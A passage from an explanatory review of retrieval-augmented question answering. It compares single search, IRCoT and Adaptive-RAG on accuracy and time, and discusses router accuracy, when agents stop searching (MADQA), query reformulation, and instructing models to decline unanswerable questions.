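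The table shows F1 with a model of 3 billion parameters. Times are multiples of the time a single search takes.

| Dataset | Single search, F1 | IRCoT, F1 | IRCoT, time | Adaptive-RAG, F1 | Adaptive-RAG, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (single-hop) | 39.3 | 35.6 | 9.0 | 38.3 | 2.0 |
| Natural Questions (single-hop) | 47.3 | 47.8 | 10.2 | 47.3 | 1.0 |
| TriviaQA (single-hop) | 62.4 | 62.4 | 9.2 | 60.7 | 1.5 |
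| MuSiQue (multi-hop) | 22.8 | 31.9 | 7.6 | 31.8 | 6.6 |
| HotpotQA (multi-hop) | 46.2 | 56.5 | 9.4 | 53.8 | 6.0 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA (multi-hop) | 47.9 | 58.9 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 4.7 |

On the single-hop datasets, IRCoT took nine or ten times as long as one search and scored almost no higher. On the multi-hop datasets, it took a similar amount of extra time and scored 9 to 11 points higher. A question took 0.35 seconds on the memory route, 3.08 seconds with one search and 27.18 seconds with repeated searches. With the mix of routes that the classifier chose, the average comes to about 12 seconds, less than half the time of using IRCoT for every question.

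The saving came with lower accuracy, most visibly on 2WikiMultihopQA, where Adaptive-RAG lost most of IRCoT's advantage. Its classifier chose the recorded route only 54.5% of the time. It sent 31% of the questions that needed repeated searches to a single search, and it recognized only about 31% of the questions the model could answer from memory. A classifier less than a tenth the size did nearly as well, so a larger one may not solve the problem.

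With perfect routing, average F1 would have been 56.3, compared with 46.9 for the real classifier and 48.9 for always using IRCoT. The 56.3 figure overstates what a better classifier could achieve, because Jeong and colleagues based the perfect choices on which routes had succeeded. Some of those successes were lucky guesses that no one could predict from the question.

A question's wording also doesn't always show how many searches it needs. The question about Elaine Duke looks multi-hop, but a single article contained everything the agent needed. A router that chooses a search method in advance would probably choose repeated searches, while an agent that decides after each result whether to search again can stop after one.

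Some methods let the model decide whether to search as it answers. FLARE searches when the model's confidence in what it is writing seems low. In Kim and colleagues' tests, it averaged 15.0% exact match, almost the same as no search (14.8%) and far below a single search (23.8%). It seems to have rarely searched when it needed to. Search-R1 and PRO-Step, which were trained to decide when to search, did much better. These comparisons all use small models, and they measure accuracy more than whether the models avoid unnecessary searches.

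### Do agents know when to stop?

In *How Agents and Humans Reason Over Document Collections*, a talk about MADQA, Borchmann, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2026) said that an agent can't be trusted to know when to spend more effort and when to stop. They report that the best agents match people's accuracy but are five times less efficient.

Part of their evidence is a measure of how accuracy changes with effort. They sort the questions from the fewest steps to the most and keep a running total of how far the agent is ahead of its own average. If *y*<sub>j</sub> is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *ȳ* is the overall accuracy, then after *k* questions the total is

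*D*<sub>k</sub> = (*y*<sub>1</sub> − *ȳ*) + … + (*y*<sub>k</sub> − *ȳ*)

The score is the gap between the highest and lowest values of *D*. A low score means accuracy was about the same however many steps the agent took. People scored 14.6, Gemini 3 Pro 25.8 and GPT-5 52.6. If GPT-5's total rose to a single peak, the model got about 53 more of its quicker questions right than expected from its average accuracy.

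A high score doesn't prove that effort was wasted, because even a sensible searcher spends longer on harder questions and gets fewer of them right. People were right 86% of the time when they answered in under a minute and 68% when they took more than ten minutes. An agent that does badly at every level of effort can also get a low score. GPT-4.1 Nano, for example, scored 28.6 with only 19.5% accuracy. A direct test of wasted effort would stop some runs early, let matching runs continue, and compare the results.

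After a failed search, agents often made small changes to the query, while people quickly switched strategy. Agents that changed their queries more tended to be more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its queries the most, and GPT-4.1 Nano barely changed them. Stronger models differ in many other ways, so the correlation doesn't prove that changing queries more improves accuracy, but it suggests that the number of searches matters less than whether each one tries something new.

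Telling models that they can decline unanswerable questions can reduce some of the waste. On OverSearchQA, this instruction raised correct refusals across six models from 50.2% to 60.2% and cut the cost per correct response by about a quarter, but accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.9%. If errors on both kinds of question count equally, the instruction improves overall accuracy only when more than about 13% of the questions are unanswerable.
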